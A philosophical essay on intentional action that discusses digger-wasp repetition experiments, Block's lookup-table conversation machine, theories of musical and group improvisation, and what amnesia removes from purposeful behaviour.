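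Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is the most systematic. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey in random order to fifteen positions between two and eight centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, and ten broke the loop by drawing the prey in from one of the unusual positions. Five gave up searching for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons. After the full procedure, Brockmann put the prey back where the wasp had originally left it, and the wasp always drew it in.

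These results refute the claim that digger wasps always repeat themselves endlessly, but they do not support the claim that the wasps easily see through the trick. Of the 22 wasps that either finished Brockmann's procedure or escaped from it, twelve never escaped, and their behaviour fits Wooldridge's story quite well.

### Why a wasp might go in again

Even though the wasp has just inspected the burrow, the second visit may be useful as a way to turn round. Teschner noticed that some wasps enter head first, turn round inside and come out facing the prey, ready to drag it in. To pass the cricket test, such a wasp has to learn to turn at the entrance instead. We don't know whether Fabre's wasps turned inside the burrow, but if they did, this would partly explain their persistence.

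Other explanations concern what can go wrong. Parasites are regularly present near the nests, so a burrow that was clear a minute ago may no longer be. Brockmann found that prey can easily become stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. She thought repeatedly repositioning the prey and going back in was "almost certainly an adaptive response" to that danger. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes out. On sandy slopes, caterpillars often slide away, so something like the cricket test happens without an experimenter.

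If these explanations are right, repeating the visit is a sensible policy for a wasp to inherit, but it does not follow that the wasp has a reason for the visit. Natural selection can favour a routine because it keeps parasites out, even if no wasp knows what a parasite is. Similarly, the card above the café's machine may specify thirty seconds for a good reason that Ines has never heard. But unlike the wasp, Ines can have her own reason for following the card, such as wanting to keep her job.

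Wasps also behave more flexibly in the cricket test than the anecdote suggests. Brockmann's wasps found their prey in one position after another and dragged it back to the entrance each time. This is guided behaviour by Frankfurt's standard, because the wasp corrected for something that had thrown the routine off course. But a wasp in the loop does not correct her failure to get the prey inside the burrow. She is flexible in getting the cricket to the entrance but rigid in what she does once it is there. Whether her behaviour is flexible therefore depends on which part of the task is being described, just as whether someone acted intentionally depends on how the act is described.

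### What an escape shows

Suppose that after four visits to her burrow, a wasp drags the cricket straight in. She may have dropped the visit because it was not helping to get the cricket inside, in which case her behaviour is directed at that goal. She may have learned from her failures. Or the tendency to make the visit may have worn out after several repeats, so another of her built-in routines took over.

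Baerends's own explanation is closest to the idea of switching between routines. He held that an animal has a hierarchy of internal states, which he called *Stimmungen* (moods), each of which allows some actions and excludes others. A wasp in the state for drawing in a caterpillar tends to repeat the usual sequence, but can switch to another movement that belongs to the same state. Because this state is low in the hierarchy, she has few movements to switch to, so she takes a long time to escape the repetition.

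If the wasps were learning something lasting, they should escape sooner when tested again. The Peckhams' wasp did not, making four visits, then four, then seven. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four remained stuck and five broke out, proportions not very different from those in the first test. A wasp might still learn something that lasts a few minutes and is gone by morning, but such learning would be hard to tell from a tendency that wears out and recovers.

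To test whether the escape is directed at the goal, an experimenter would have to change whether the visit is useful. Once a wasp had stopped making the visit, the experimenter could block the burrow with a pebble that only a visit would reveal. If the wasp resumed her visits, this would suggest that she had dropped them because they were not helping. If the tendency to visit had simply worn out, she would drag the cricket into the pebble. The logic is the same as in outcome devaluation. None of the experiments that Keijzer describes tests the wasp's visit in this way.

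A wasp that Teschner numbered 91 provides better evidence. She had brought her caterpillar up a steep slope to her burrow, but the first six times she turned round to grab it, it slid away. The seventh time, she took hold of the caterpillar in the middle instead of at the front, hauled it up until it lay above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned. Then she drew it in. She did more than leave out a step. Her new movements kept the caterpillar from sliding away, as we would expect if she was trying to get it into the burrow. But this is one observation of one wasp, and she may have varied her grip for no reason and been lucky. It would help to know whether she used the new method with her next caterpillar.

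Baerends also found that the cricket test is done at one of the wasp's least flexible moments. *Ammophila adriaansei* tends several burrows at once, each at a different stage. On some days she visits a burrow without bringing food, and how much she brings later depends on what she found. Baerends showed this by building plaster nests in which he could count and change the caterpillars. The wasp adjusted her deliveries to the larva's growth and the food remaining, and a single inspection could affect what she did for the rest of that day and even the next. This requires memory, and her behaviour varies with what her young need.

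### Creatures that cannot learn and people who do not

People also get stuck repeating an action that isn't working. Ines presses the switch on the café's coffee grinder and nothing happens. She presses it again, harder, and then three more times, before a colleague asks whether the grinder is plugged in. She briefly looks as sphexish as a wasp, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't know what the switch is for. The colleague's question is enough to make her check the plug, and the next time the grinder doesn't start, she will probably check it first.

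This is why O'Brien requires only a capacity for flexible behaviour. Her imagined bee keeps flying at a barrier because the sight of nectar directly triggers its flight. To be flexible enough to stop, it would need to update its information about the world. It would also need something like a desire for the nectar, which could lose its force once the bee registered that the nectar was out of reach. She adds that an agent must have some independence from the desires that nature or a designer gave it, because otherwise it is more like a place where causes meet than a source of behaviour.

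A creature can be quite flexible without thinking about reasons. O'Brien describes a hungry cat that notices a large dog while stalking a pigeon. The cat breaks off, lies down in the sun and watches to see whether the dog goes away. She stipulates that it does not judge that going on would be a mistake or compare its options. Its fear changes what it does. She contrasts the cat with a child who reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and decides to leave the apple because it belongs to her friend. The cat and the child can both abandon a course of action when circumstances change, but only the child can think that she ought to.

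It is hard to show that a creature lacks the capacity altogether. Fabre stopped at forty trials because he ran out of patience. Baerends's wasps sometimes needed twenty, so one of the twelve that completed Brockmann's procedure might have escaped on a sixteenth trial. But the wasps that escaped in Fabre's second colony do not prove that those in his first could have, because members of the same species can differ in what they are able to learn.

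With people we usually have much more evidence. Someone with a compulsion may check the stove ten times before leaving the house and be unable to stop. But she can say that the gas was off the first time, be embarrassed about going back, and ask her husband to lock up instead. She is still flexible in almost everything except the checking itself. Ines's case is milder, since nothing prevented her from looking at the plug. We can reasonably tell her that she should have thought of it sooner. This would make no sense for a wasp that couldn't learn from the first four visits, even if its behaviour looked similar. The same distinction applies to a software agent that reissues a failed command, since it may or may not be able to use the error message.

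### A conversation from stored replies

The wasp example shows that we can infer too much from rigid behaviour. Varied behaviour can also mislead. René Descartes thought that a machine's inability to vary its behaviour enough would always expose it. He calls reason "a universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* entry. He argued that a machine would need a separate arrangement of its parts for each action, and that it was practically impossible for a machine to have enough arrangements to cope with everything in life.

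In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine with enough scripted replies for an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Since people can type only so much in an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposes that a team of programmers has listed every conversation in which one party's remarks make sense throughout. To give the replies a consistent character, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

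The machine does little more than look up replies. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth. In a tidier version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though someone has already written a sensible answer to anything the judge might say to test it.

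Block argues against a behaviourist definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. This definition avoids some familiar objections to behaviourism. Behaviour is not sufficient for pain, because a good enough actor could behave exactly as if he were in pain without being in pain. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block's machine is meant to show that this is possible. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

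Block denies that his conclusion is prejudiced against unfamiliar minds, because he rules out only one way of producing the behaviour. Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent. He compares his machine to Jones, who seems brilliant at chess until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other. Block adds that even without programmers to copy from, if the same machine had come into existence by a cosmic accident, it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

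Block extends the argument from conversation to everything people do. Our senses can distinguish only finitely many situations in a given time, so in principle a robot could store a suitable movement for each. In another paper, Block points out that the same motions might be throwing if one mental state caused them and a dance to get ants off if another did. If his conversation machine has no thoughts, it has no beliefs or desires to cause its replies and no knowledge of what it is saying or why. It would then fail both Davidson's test and Anscombe's, although it would give a perfect answer to "Why did you say that?"

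### Objections to the lookup machine

The most common objection is that such a machine could not exist. Block roughly estimates that it would need 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that there are about 10<sup>367</sup> possible messages for the judge's first turn alone, even with tight limits on vocabulary and length. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a single conceivable exception refutes the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly.

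That reply works against a definition of thinking, but not against a more modest claim. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot think Turing never meant to define thinking, and that his test has to work only in the actual world. If no real machine could store enough replies, then a real machine that passes must be producing its replies some other way. The impossibility of Block's machine therefore matters a great deal to what we can infer from a good conversation, though not to what intelligence is.

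Others object that the machine passes only because the test has a fixed length. Block answers that people also die before they can finish a sufficiently long test. Dennett suggested adding to the definition that the system must produce its sensible replies without an explosive growth in its search. Block welcomed this as a concession, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. But he also thought it raised a dilemma. If the system must avoid the explosion, human beings may not qualify, because our methods may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, some version of his machine may qualify too.

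A different reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Its behaviour might seem to fall short in at least one respect, since it can say nothing informed about events after the programmers finished. Block had considered this and thought it harmless, because a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years would still be intelligent. But Crusoe could look out of the window and tell us about the weather. To match him, the machine would need stored responses to everything it might see as well as everything it might read, so Block needs the extension to the senses.

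In his own, more basic objection, McDermott first rejects Block's account of where the replies come from. He imagines actors who improvise Aunt Bertha's answers while the judge types, then a larger team that prepares answers to every possible next message, and a still larger one that stays two or three messages ahead. In each case the judge is talking to the actors, with a delay. Writing the whole tree beforehand only makes the delay longer, so McDermott thinks a table produced this way is not a proper candidate for the test.

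But the table could be made in a different way. Suppose a computer program accurately models a person's mind, apart perhaps from conscious experience. In an hour it can pass through only finitely many states, so a set of rules could automatically convert it into a tree with a place for each state. McDermott argues that we should attribute to the tree any mental states we would attribute to the original program, since the tree is just an optimised version that runs for less time. People think the tree is stupid because they look at the simple procedure that searches it, when they should consider the whole table.

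This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system must be mindless just because we can describe it as a table. It is less clear that the conversion preserves what matters for acting on reasons. McDermott mentions a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program would store the name once and look it up when needed, so changing the stored name to Michio would change every later use of it. The table has a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. If we changed one entry from Pradeep to Michio, the machine would give one wrong answer and still call him Pradeep everywhere else.

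So nothing in the table seems to function as a single belief that the judge's name is Pradeep. McDermott could answer that the machine's position in the tree functions as that belief, since the machine reaches that branch only if the judge gives that name, and the branch determines everything it says afterwards. The position does explain each reply, but not why the replies agree with one another. They agree because one piece of information shaped all of them when the program or people produced the table. Block's machine is like the card above the café's coffee machine, with a line added for every order that any customer could ever place. Its replies fit the situation because the program or people that produced the table worked out in advance what would fit.

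### Flexibility as evidence

To act intentionally, an agent seems to need some capacity to adjust what it does, as O'Brien says. If a system would go through the same motions whatever happened, we would have no grounds for saying it was aiming at one result of those motions rather than another. But the action itself does not have to be flexible. Ines can follow the card to the second, and a person with a compulsion can check the stove on purpose while being unable to leave it alone.

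Flexibility is not enough either. The spider corrects its footing and the wasp retrieves her cricket, but neither correction shows that the animal has a reason for what it does or knows what it is doing. Block's machine adjusts to every remark and may have no goals. His argument leaves open whether a more demanding kind of flexibility would be enough, but that flexibility would have to concern how the system produces its behaviour, so we could not identify it from the behaviour alone.

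Flexibility is therefore evidence of a goal, and it is stronger evidence when the behaviour is harder to explain in other ways. An animal or a program can easily contain two or three fixed routines and a rule for switching between them, so an escape after three repeats proves little. Preparing a response for every turn of a long conversation would take far more storage, so it soon becomes hard to believe that the agent is just looking up its responses. The evidence is strongest when the obstacle is new, the change in behaviour suits that obstacle, and the agent applies what it has found to other situations. Wasp 91 seems to meet the second condition, and Ines will meet the third if she checks the plug when the café's dishwasher fails to start.

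None of this evidence directly shows whether an agent intends to repeat itself. In the first colony Fabre studied, he and a wasp each did much the same thing forty times. Fabre kept moving the wasp's cricket to see whether she would respond as she had before, so he had the earlier trials in mind and repeated them on purpose. The wasp may have been pursuing a goal each time she found the cricket in the wrong place and put it back, but nothing she did suggests that she was trying to repeat her earlier actions.

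## Improvisation: acting without a complete plan

A wasp that escapes from her loop may only have switched to another built-in routine. But Ines can improvise, which means deciding what to do while doing it, in response to what has happened so far. When the café's grinder breaks, she crushes some beans with a rolling pin, sees that the powder is too coarse for the machine, and decides to boil it in a pan.

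Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from cases like this. Some think people can't act intelligently, or perhaps even intentionally, without improvising a little. If so, agents that only repeat themselves may not act intelligently or intentionally. Others find it hard to see how improvisation could be intentional, since Ines hadn't planned to use a pan when she picked up the rolling pin.

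### Skill and drill

Gilbert Ryle is the main source of the first view. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he observes that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet we call neither of them intelligent. A skilled person also meets a standard, but she does so by applying it. She is ready to notice and correct her lapses and to learn from other people's examples.

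Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017) explain in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* that Ryle connects this contrast with two ways of acquiring an ability, drill and training. Drill is mere repetition and produces habits, whose performances are "replicas of their predecessors". Training includes some drill, but the teacher also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. She has learned them properly when she can answer any of the sums out of order and can work out how many toes six people have.

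Ryle does not think this judgement has to come before the movement. A good tennis player applies what he has learned to a ball he has never faced before, and he can do so cunningly or stupidly without stopping to reflect, because his thinking and playing are a single activity.

In "Improvisation" (1976), Ryle extended this idea to most of what people do. Situations never recur exactly. Even on her usual route, a driver meets different traffic every day. If she only repeated what she did yesterday, she would not be responding to what is new today, so a response to a partly new situation must be partly new. Ryle's improviser is trained, but she applies her training to something it did not cover. In *Time as experience/experience as temporality*, Colapietro (2013) even calls improvisation the characteristic form of human action, and takes ordinary conversation as a model for it.

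Drilled behaviour can still be intentional. A child who can only recite her times tables recites them on purpose, even though she doesn't understand multiplication. Ryle's own example of a soldier who obediently fixes his bayonet also supports this. Ryle says that calling the act obedient implies that the soldier has learned some lessons and not forgotten them. But even if his movements exactly replicate yesterday's, he is still obeying an order, which is something people do on purpose. Ryle's contrast is a good account of the difference between skill and habit, but applying it to intention would require a further argument that nobody can act on purpose without adapting to what is new.

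### Can there be an intention without a plan?

*'Mind the Gap'. Improvisation as an Intentional Action* (Bertinetto, 2015) attributes the opposing argument to Mathias Rousselot, who has written a book on musical improvisation. According to this argument, people carry out an intention by following a plan, but an improvising musician has no plan for the notes she is about to play. If she had one, she would be executing it, not improvising. She therefore seems to be acting without an intention. Rousselot concludes that improvisation is a "quasi-action", somewhere between reflexes and habits on the one hand and voluntary action on the other.

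The simplest reply is that she can have an intention without a plan for the notes. Krueger and Salice, in *Towards a wide approach to improvisation*, describe two ways this can happen. In inexpert improvisation, a person improvises because she doesn't know how to do what she intends. For example, someone who intends to fix a clogged tap but has no idea how fiddles with it, watches some videos and makes a wrench out of duct tape. In expert improvisation, which is most common in the arts, improvising is part of what the person intends. A dancer may decide on Monday to improvise on Friday, and her audience will judge her by the standards of improvised dance.

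Neither of these intentions is about a specific movement, but the dancer's turn to the left could still be intentional. Bratman's video game player hit a target intentionally without intending to hit that particular target, because he intended something suitably related to it. The same could be true of the dancer's turn.

Bertinetto's own, more radical reply is that it is a mistake to look for the intention before the action, because anyone who separates the two must explain how they are connected. The climber's loosened grip is a counterexample to the answer that the intention causes the action. Some philosophers add intentions that guide the action while it lasts, but they must then explain how those intentions are connected with one another too. Bertinetto says that what we call prior intentions are really projects or forecasts, and that a genuine intention exists only in the acting, where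 the agent develops it as she deals with circumstances she could not foresee. Since all action is like this, improvisation is a normal case of intentional action in which the process is easy to see.

Bertinetto then needs another way to tell intentional actions from accidents, and he chooses responsibility. An agent acts intentionally if she is immediately aware of the action as her own and takes responsibility for it, and if other people would confirm this. But a man who tells a dinner guest the same story twice may agree with her that he is to blame for repeating it, even though he did not repeat it on purpose. Bertinetto could answer that the man was not aware of repeating it as he spoke. That is true, but then awareness rather than responsibility separates intentional actions from accidents, and the view is close to Anscombe's. It also seems unnecessary to deny that the dancer's decision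 on Monday is an intention, since that decision explains why she is on stage.

### What holds an improvisation together?

A dancer's decision to improvise does not explain the shape of her dance. Beisbart (2021), in *Improvisation and Action Theory*, considers this the main difficulty. When someone carries out a plan, the structure of the plan explains the structure of even a long activity. If no plan specified the overall structure in advance, action theory cannot explain it or even identify it. For example, a twenty-minute solo may have an opening, a climax and a return to the opening. The intention to improvise explains why there is a solo at all, and a series of momentary intentions might explain the individual notes, but neither explains why the solo returns to its opening.

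Bagnoli (2021), in *The springs of action in butō improvisation*, discusses an extreme case of improvisation, a Japanese dance that Hijikata Tatsumi and Ōno Kazuo developed in the 1960s. Butō dancers distrust technique and train themselves to let emotions move their bodies. In one exercise they keep their eyes open without looking at anything. Ōno said that the dance was not an intentional activity, and Bagnoli agrees that the movements spring from emotional drives rather than intentions or reasons. However, she points out that the dancers train heavily and that a limping or crouching body can be precise or imprecise. She concludes that the whole activity, from training to performance, is intentional even though parts of it are not. She says the same is true of any long activity, because it will include some automatic and routine acts. She also rejects the contrast between improvising and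 deliberating, since both require the ability to see and use what a situation offers.

This explains how Ōno could be partly right, but it does not solve Beisbart's problem. A patient who attends physiotherapy is also doing something intentionally, although a therapist moves her arm for part of the session. The butō dancer's movements seem to be his own in a way that the patient's are not. His training may account for this, since it has shaped how he responds to his emotions. But past training does not explain how the movements in a particular performance fit together.

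*Inquiry in Action* suggests instead that some intentions do not at first specify what it would take to carry them out, and that the agent discovers this while acting on them. Someone may begin a letter of condolence with no idea of what she wants to say, reject two sentences as false, and find in the third what the letter is about. By the end she has a definite intention that explains the rest of the letter, but she wrote the first paragraph before she had it.

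### Playing together without a plan

Improvising in a group adds the problem of coordination. On Bratman's account, people share an intention when three conditions hold. Each intends that they do the thing together. Each also intends that they do it because of each person's intention, and through detailed plans that fit together. All of this is common knowledge among them.

A string quartet that has rehearsed a piece by Bartók satisfies these conditions. All four players know how the piece should sound, so each can work out when to come in. Two people who pick up opposite ends of a sofa may never have discussed how to move it, but the plan is obvious to both. If four musicians agree only to improvise freely, with no tune or chord sequence, nobody can work out the first note from their intention to make music together. Two friends strolling with no destination are in the same position at each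 corner. Some philosophers call these cases freely improvised joint actions and argue that Bratman's theory wrongly excludes them, because it requires plans that the participants don't have and don't need.

These critics keep most of Bratman's account but replace the plans with two simpler kinds of intention. Each friend intends that they carry on walking together. Each also forms intentions for the next moment, such as turning left toward the river, which fit what the two have just done and leave the other free to respond. This seems to describe the stroll better than a shared plan does, but it does not require us to attribute an intention to the group over and above those of its members. Hasan and Kayle (2021), in *Unplanned Coordination*, apply a "reductive" theory of collective action to ensemble dance improvisation, in which the dancers have great individual freedom and no detailed plans.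 The objection to Bratman is therefore fairly narrow, and concerns whether the intentions that people share must be parts of plans.

The musicians still need some way to decide what to play. *Habitually breaking habits*, which draws on fieldwork with large improvising ensembles, describes their decisions as unfolding through feedback from the music. *On Sense-Making, Groove, and Choice in Experimental Improvised Music* (Bergamin and Williams, 2025) quotes the tuba player Robin Hayward, who answered "You ask it" when asked how he knows what the music needs.

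Sometimes a player's response changes what another player has done. At a concert by the Instant Composers Pool, the trumpeter Thomas Heberer was playing variations on a short motif, and two of his colleagues thought the piece was ending. Then the pianist, Misha Mengelberg, began playing harmonies under the motif. This turned out to start a new section, so what had sounded like an ending became a transition.

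### Plans that look back

According to the International Lexicon of Aesthetics, in improvisation generally, later events affect the meaning and value of what the performers have already done. In his doctoral thesis, *How to improvise*, Diggin turns this idea into a theory of action. On what he calls the standard view, people perform long actions by planning them in advance. An improviser instead plans her action while she performs it, so her plan must include things she has already done. Diggin calls intentions that include past acts "retroplans". A retroplan represents an earlier act as something to have been done under a new description, namely as part of the larger action the agent is now performing.

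Suppose that Lena sits down at a piano and plays nine notes: C, E, G, A flat, G, F, E, D flat, C.

She plays the first C only to hear how the piano sounds in the room. She likes it, so she adds the E and the G above it. The three notes make up a C major chord, and the C is now the bottom of a rising figure that she did not have in mind when she played it.

For the fourth note she reaches for A but hits A flat, which isn't in C major and sounds wrong. She could slide up to the A, which would make the A flat a step on the way, but she drops back to G, and the two notes sound like a sigh. She likes this too. F and E are the same distance apart as A flat and G, so when she plays them next, the first sigh becomes the first of a pair. D flat and C make a third sigh and bring her back to the note she started on, so the opening chord is now the first half of an arch.

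According to Diggin, Lena has done more than change how her early notes would strike a listener. When she plays the F, she intends the A flat and the G to have been the first in a series of sighs, and by continuing the series she makes it true that she was beginning one when she played them. Diggin thinks that an improviser can in this way settle afterwards that she performed the earlier act intentionally under the new description. He says this is possible because the kinds of action that people can improvise are "temporally emergent", which seems to mean that what someone is doing at one moment can depend on how the whole action develops. On his website, he defends a similar view of language, on which the meaning of a word can depend partly on how people will use it in the future.

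Part of this is uncontroversial, since a woman who plants an apple tree has planted the first tree of an orchard only if more trees follow. It is much less obvious that she can make it true, ten years later, that she planted the first tree of an orchard *intentionally*. On the causal theory this looks impossible, because an intention Lena forms at the fifth note cannot cause her to play the fourth. Anscombe's test gives the same result. If someone had stopped Lena after the A flat and asked why she played it, she would have said she didn't mean to.

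Diggin's view is more plausible for the opening C than for the A flat. Lena played the C on purpose, without having settled whether anything would follow from it. When she makes it the start of an arch, she adds to a purpose she had left open. The A flat was a slip, and it seems better to say that she hit it by accident and then used it on purpose. If her later playing made the slip itself intentional, she would not differ in this respect from a pianist who had aimed at A flat all along.

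We can accept this limit and still use retroplans to answer Beisbart. The phrase has a structure because Lena completes a plan for it as she plays, and the completed plan includes the notes she has already played, whether or not she meant to. The letter of condolence gets its structure in the same way. Its writer may keep her first paragraph because she now sees it as leading up to the third.

A retroplan also differs from an excuse because it affects what the agent does next. A man who trips on the stairs and says "I meant to do that" has only redescribed what happened, whereas Lena's retroplan is her reason for following the first sigh with F and E. If she had played unrelated notes and claimed afterwards that the A flat began a series, we would have no reason to believe her.

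### Keeping hold of what one has done

If Diggin is right, an improviser has to retain what she has just done. Lena can intend the F and the E to answer the first sigh only if she still has that sigh in mind. If she forgot each note as soon as she played the next, her fingers might still produce the same nine notes, from habit or by luck, and a listener would hear an arch. She could play each note intentionally, but she could not intend to answer a sigh she had forgotten, or to finish on the note where she began.

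Someone who follows a script needs less memory for this purpose. When Ines makes coffee from the card, she can see from the machine that the cup is in place and the coffee is not yet in, and then find the next step on the card. The card lists the steps in order, but when she improvises with the rolling pin and the pan, she has to do more of the ordering herself.

An improviser's memory of the music can be brief and vague. In *Improvising with Technology*, De Souza writes that when he starts to improvise he does not know exactly what he will play, and that afterwards he does not know exactly what he has played. This fits Diggin's account, because De Souza may have had the notes in mind for as long as he was using them. An improviser also does not need to remember every detail. To return to the mood of an opening, a player may only need to remember that it was low and quiet.

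How long the memory must last depends on the size of the larger action. An improviser who answers the last two notes must remember them for only a second or so, but one who brings back an opening theme may have to remember it for ten minutes. Diggin even argues that a person's entire life can be a single improvisation, which would require her to remember a good deal of it. An amnesic patient might therefore be able to improvise on a small scale but not on a large one, depending on how long he remembers what he has done. A recording could help him, but if he did not recognise the playing as his own, he would be building on a tune he had heard rather than on something he had done.

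Memory also allows an improviser to repeat herself on purpose, as Lena does when she repeats her first sigh at a lower pitch. Other repetitions in improvised music are habits. Bertinetto notes that musicians practise until they can play some passages without thinking, which frees their attention but can lead them into stale repetition. He adds that John Cage and Theodor Adorno criticised improvisation because they believed improvisers had only habit to draw on. A player who habitually returns to his favourite phrase for the third time in a night may be playing it on purpose without intending to repeat it.

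### Dice and ready-made phrases

Dice could also have produced Lena's nine notes. A tune made by throwing dice is unplanned and varies more than most improvisations, but each throw is independent of the last, whereas Lena's notes depend on one another. If she had hit the A she was reaching for, her drop to G would have been twice as large, and she might have answered it with another drop of that size, from F to E flat.

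Dependence on earlier notes is still not enough. A simple program could choose each note at random from those that most often follow the previous two in a collection of folk songs. (Language models also sample at random, but their odds depend on far more of what came before.) The program's choices depend on the notes it has just played, but that gives us no reason to think it is trying to do anything with them, as Lena is when she chooses the F because of how it will make the A flat sound.

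Improvisation can still involve chance. The saxophonist Evan Parker has said that the first sound of a group improvisation can be almost arbitrary, because the players are confident they can make sense of anything. Lena could throw a die to choose her opening note and improvise the other eight. Her slip had much the same effect as throwing a die.

Choosing among prepared options also differs from improvising. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, discusses how people plan for an uncertain future. One way is to intend to do one thing or another and wait to see which is better. Ines may set out for home intending to take the bus or the tram, whichever comes first. When the tram arrives, she picks an option she already had. She improvises if neither comes and she persuades the café's milkman to give her a lift.

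Block's conversation machine only gives replies that its programmers prepared. But improvisers also use prepared material. A jazz musician may know a phrase that fits the next two chords and decide what to play after it only when he hears what the drummer does. He is still improvising the solo, although it includes a ready-made phrase. *We Make Up the Rules as We Go Along* rejects the idea that improvising means being unprepared, and in music that idea is plainly wrong. We therefore have to ask which decisions the performer made in advance and which during the performance, and the answer may differ for the phrase, the solo and the whole concert.

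### Playing exactly what is written

A pianist who plays a Bach minuet without a wrong note still has to decide exactly how long to wait before the final chord, because the score does not specify it. If the hall echoes more than she expected, she plays a little slower, and if a key sticks, she strikes it harder the next time. She makes these decisions while playing, in response to what has happened so far, so by the ordinary definition she is improvising. Bertinetto accepts this consequence. He thinks every action involves some improvisation, because every plan has to be adapted to circumstances that the agent did not foresee.

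If improvisation includes adjustments as small as these, the claim that intentional action requires it is almost trivial, because it means little more than that agents guide what they do, as Frankfurt's spider does. The claim also gives us no reason to doubt that repetitive agents act intentionally, since even a commuter who remembers nothing of the drive braked when the car in front did.

We could make the claim more interesting by requiring the agent to settle part of her goal, and not only the means to it, as she acts. The pianist would not count, because she slows down to get the sound she already wanted. She would count if she noticed a left-hand melody she had never heard before and decided to bring it out from then on. But this version of the claim is false, because Ines made her first coffee from the card on purpose and had no wish to settle anything about it herself. Very short actions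 are a problem even for the weaker version. Someone who flips a light switch has usually finished before there is anything to adjust to, so at most she needs the capacity to adjust that O'Brien requires.

Ryle is still right that no script covers everything. The pianist's score has no instructions for what to do if it falls off the stand, and the card in the café has none for a broken grinder. An agent who understands what a script is for can often carry on in situations it doesn't cover, unlike one who can only produce the listed steps. *Inquiry in Action* adds that even someone who acts rationally on a definite intention can fall short of full agency if nothing that happens along the way could change her mind about it. But people who fall short of full agency can still do things on purpose.

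Exact repetition can leave room for improvisation. Bach's minuet has a repeat sign, so the pianist plays the first half again, note for note. She remembers that the bass was too loud the first time and plays it more softly. She is following a script and repeating herself on purpose, but she improvises the change in the bass in response to her own earlier playing.

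## Memory: what amnesia removes from intentional action and what it leaves

When the pianist repeats the first half of the minuet, she softens the bass because she remembers that it was too loud. If she forgot each passage as soon as she played it, she could still read the score and play Bach on purpose, but she could not correct a fault she had forgotten. She might also play the first half a third time, because the repeat sign would look the same whether or not she had already followed it.

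Some people with amnesia are in roughly this position for a few hours, and others for the rest of their lives. What they can still do intentionally depends on which kinds of memory they have lost.

### Four kinds of memory

Ines uses four kinds of memory when she makes a customer's coffee. Working memory holds information for seconds during a task, and she uses it to keep track of an order for one coffee without milk. Procedural memory stores skills and habits, such as pressing the grounds level, which she can use without recalling how she learned them. Semantic memory covers general facts, including facts about oneself, and she uses it to know that milk goes sour and that she works in a café. Episodic memory covers particular events in her own past, such as the morning the grinder broke.

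The first three kinds let her keep her aim in mind, know how to pursue it and know the relevant facts. She could also know what she has already done without episodic memory. Hoerl (1999), in *Memory, Amnesia, and the Past*, imagines finding a photograph of a walk along a beach, with the date of his fifth birthday on the back. He could then remember *that* he walked along the beach that day without remembering the walk. Similarly, Ines may remember filling the grinder, or she may only know that she must have filled it because it is full. Either is enough to stop her from filling it twice.

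Anterograde amnesia prevents people from forming lasting new memories, and retrograde amnesia deprives them of memories from before its onset. The patient H.M. had severe anterograde amnesia after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Hoerl notes that H.M. was as bad at learning new words as he was at remembering new events, so he had lost more than the ability to form episodic memories. If an amnesic patient can't do something, we therefore can't assume that doing it requires episodic memory in particular.

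### Asking the same question all day

In transient global amnesia, a person suddenly becomes unable to form new memories and recovers within a day. *A Case of Transient Global Amnesia* (2022) gives its annual incidence as 5.2 to 10 per 100,000 people, and 23.5 to 32 per 100,000 among those over fifty. According to the German Society of Neurology's guideline on transient global amnesia (2023), attacks last six to eight hours on average. During an attack, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. They know who they are but often don't know the time or what is going on, and they appear troubled. They can still drive, cook and find their way around familiar places.

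They also ask the same questions repeatedly. *Forgetting the Unforgettable* (2022) gives "What time is it?" and "How did I get here?" as examples and reports that language, calculation and reasoning remain intact. People with transient epileptic amnesia, whose attacks are usually shorter and recur about once a month, often repeat questions too.

*Transient Global Amnesia Associated with an Acute Infarction at the Cingulate Gyrus*, a case report, describes the repeated questions as "stereotyped behavior". Each time the patient asks how he got there, he doesn't know, and asking is a sensible way to find out, even if from across the room he may look like a wasp going back into her burrow. He gets an answer, then forgets it. A doctor could test whether he is asking in order to find out by leaving the answer on a card in front of him. If he kept asking just as often while reading the card, we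 would have reason to doubt that he wanted the answer.

If he does want it, he asks on purpose by Davidson's test as well as Anscombe's, but he does not repeat the question on purpose, because he doesn't know that he has asked it before. To know this, he would only need to remember the fact that he had asked, not the episode of asking, but during the attack he can't retain even that fact.

After the attack, the patient never recovers his memories of most of those hours. If he cooked lunch during the attack, he won't be able to say that evening why he used the large pan. But he may have known why while he was cooking, which is all that Anscombe's test requires.

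Someone who forgets new events within three minutes can still cook a meal that takes half an hour, though it's not obvious how. Old skills and knowledge of recipes must help, but he also needs to know how far he has got today. He can see some of his progress in the kitchen, such as the chopped onions on the board. But he can't see salt that has dissolved, so he might salt the soup twice.

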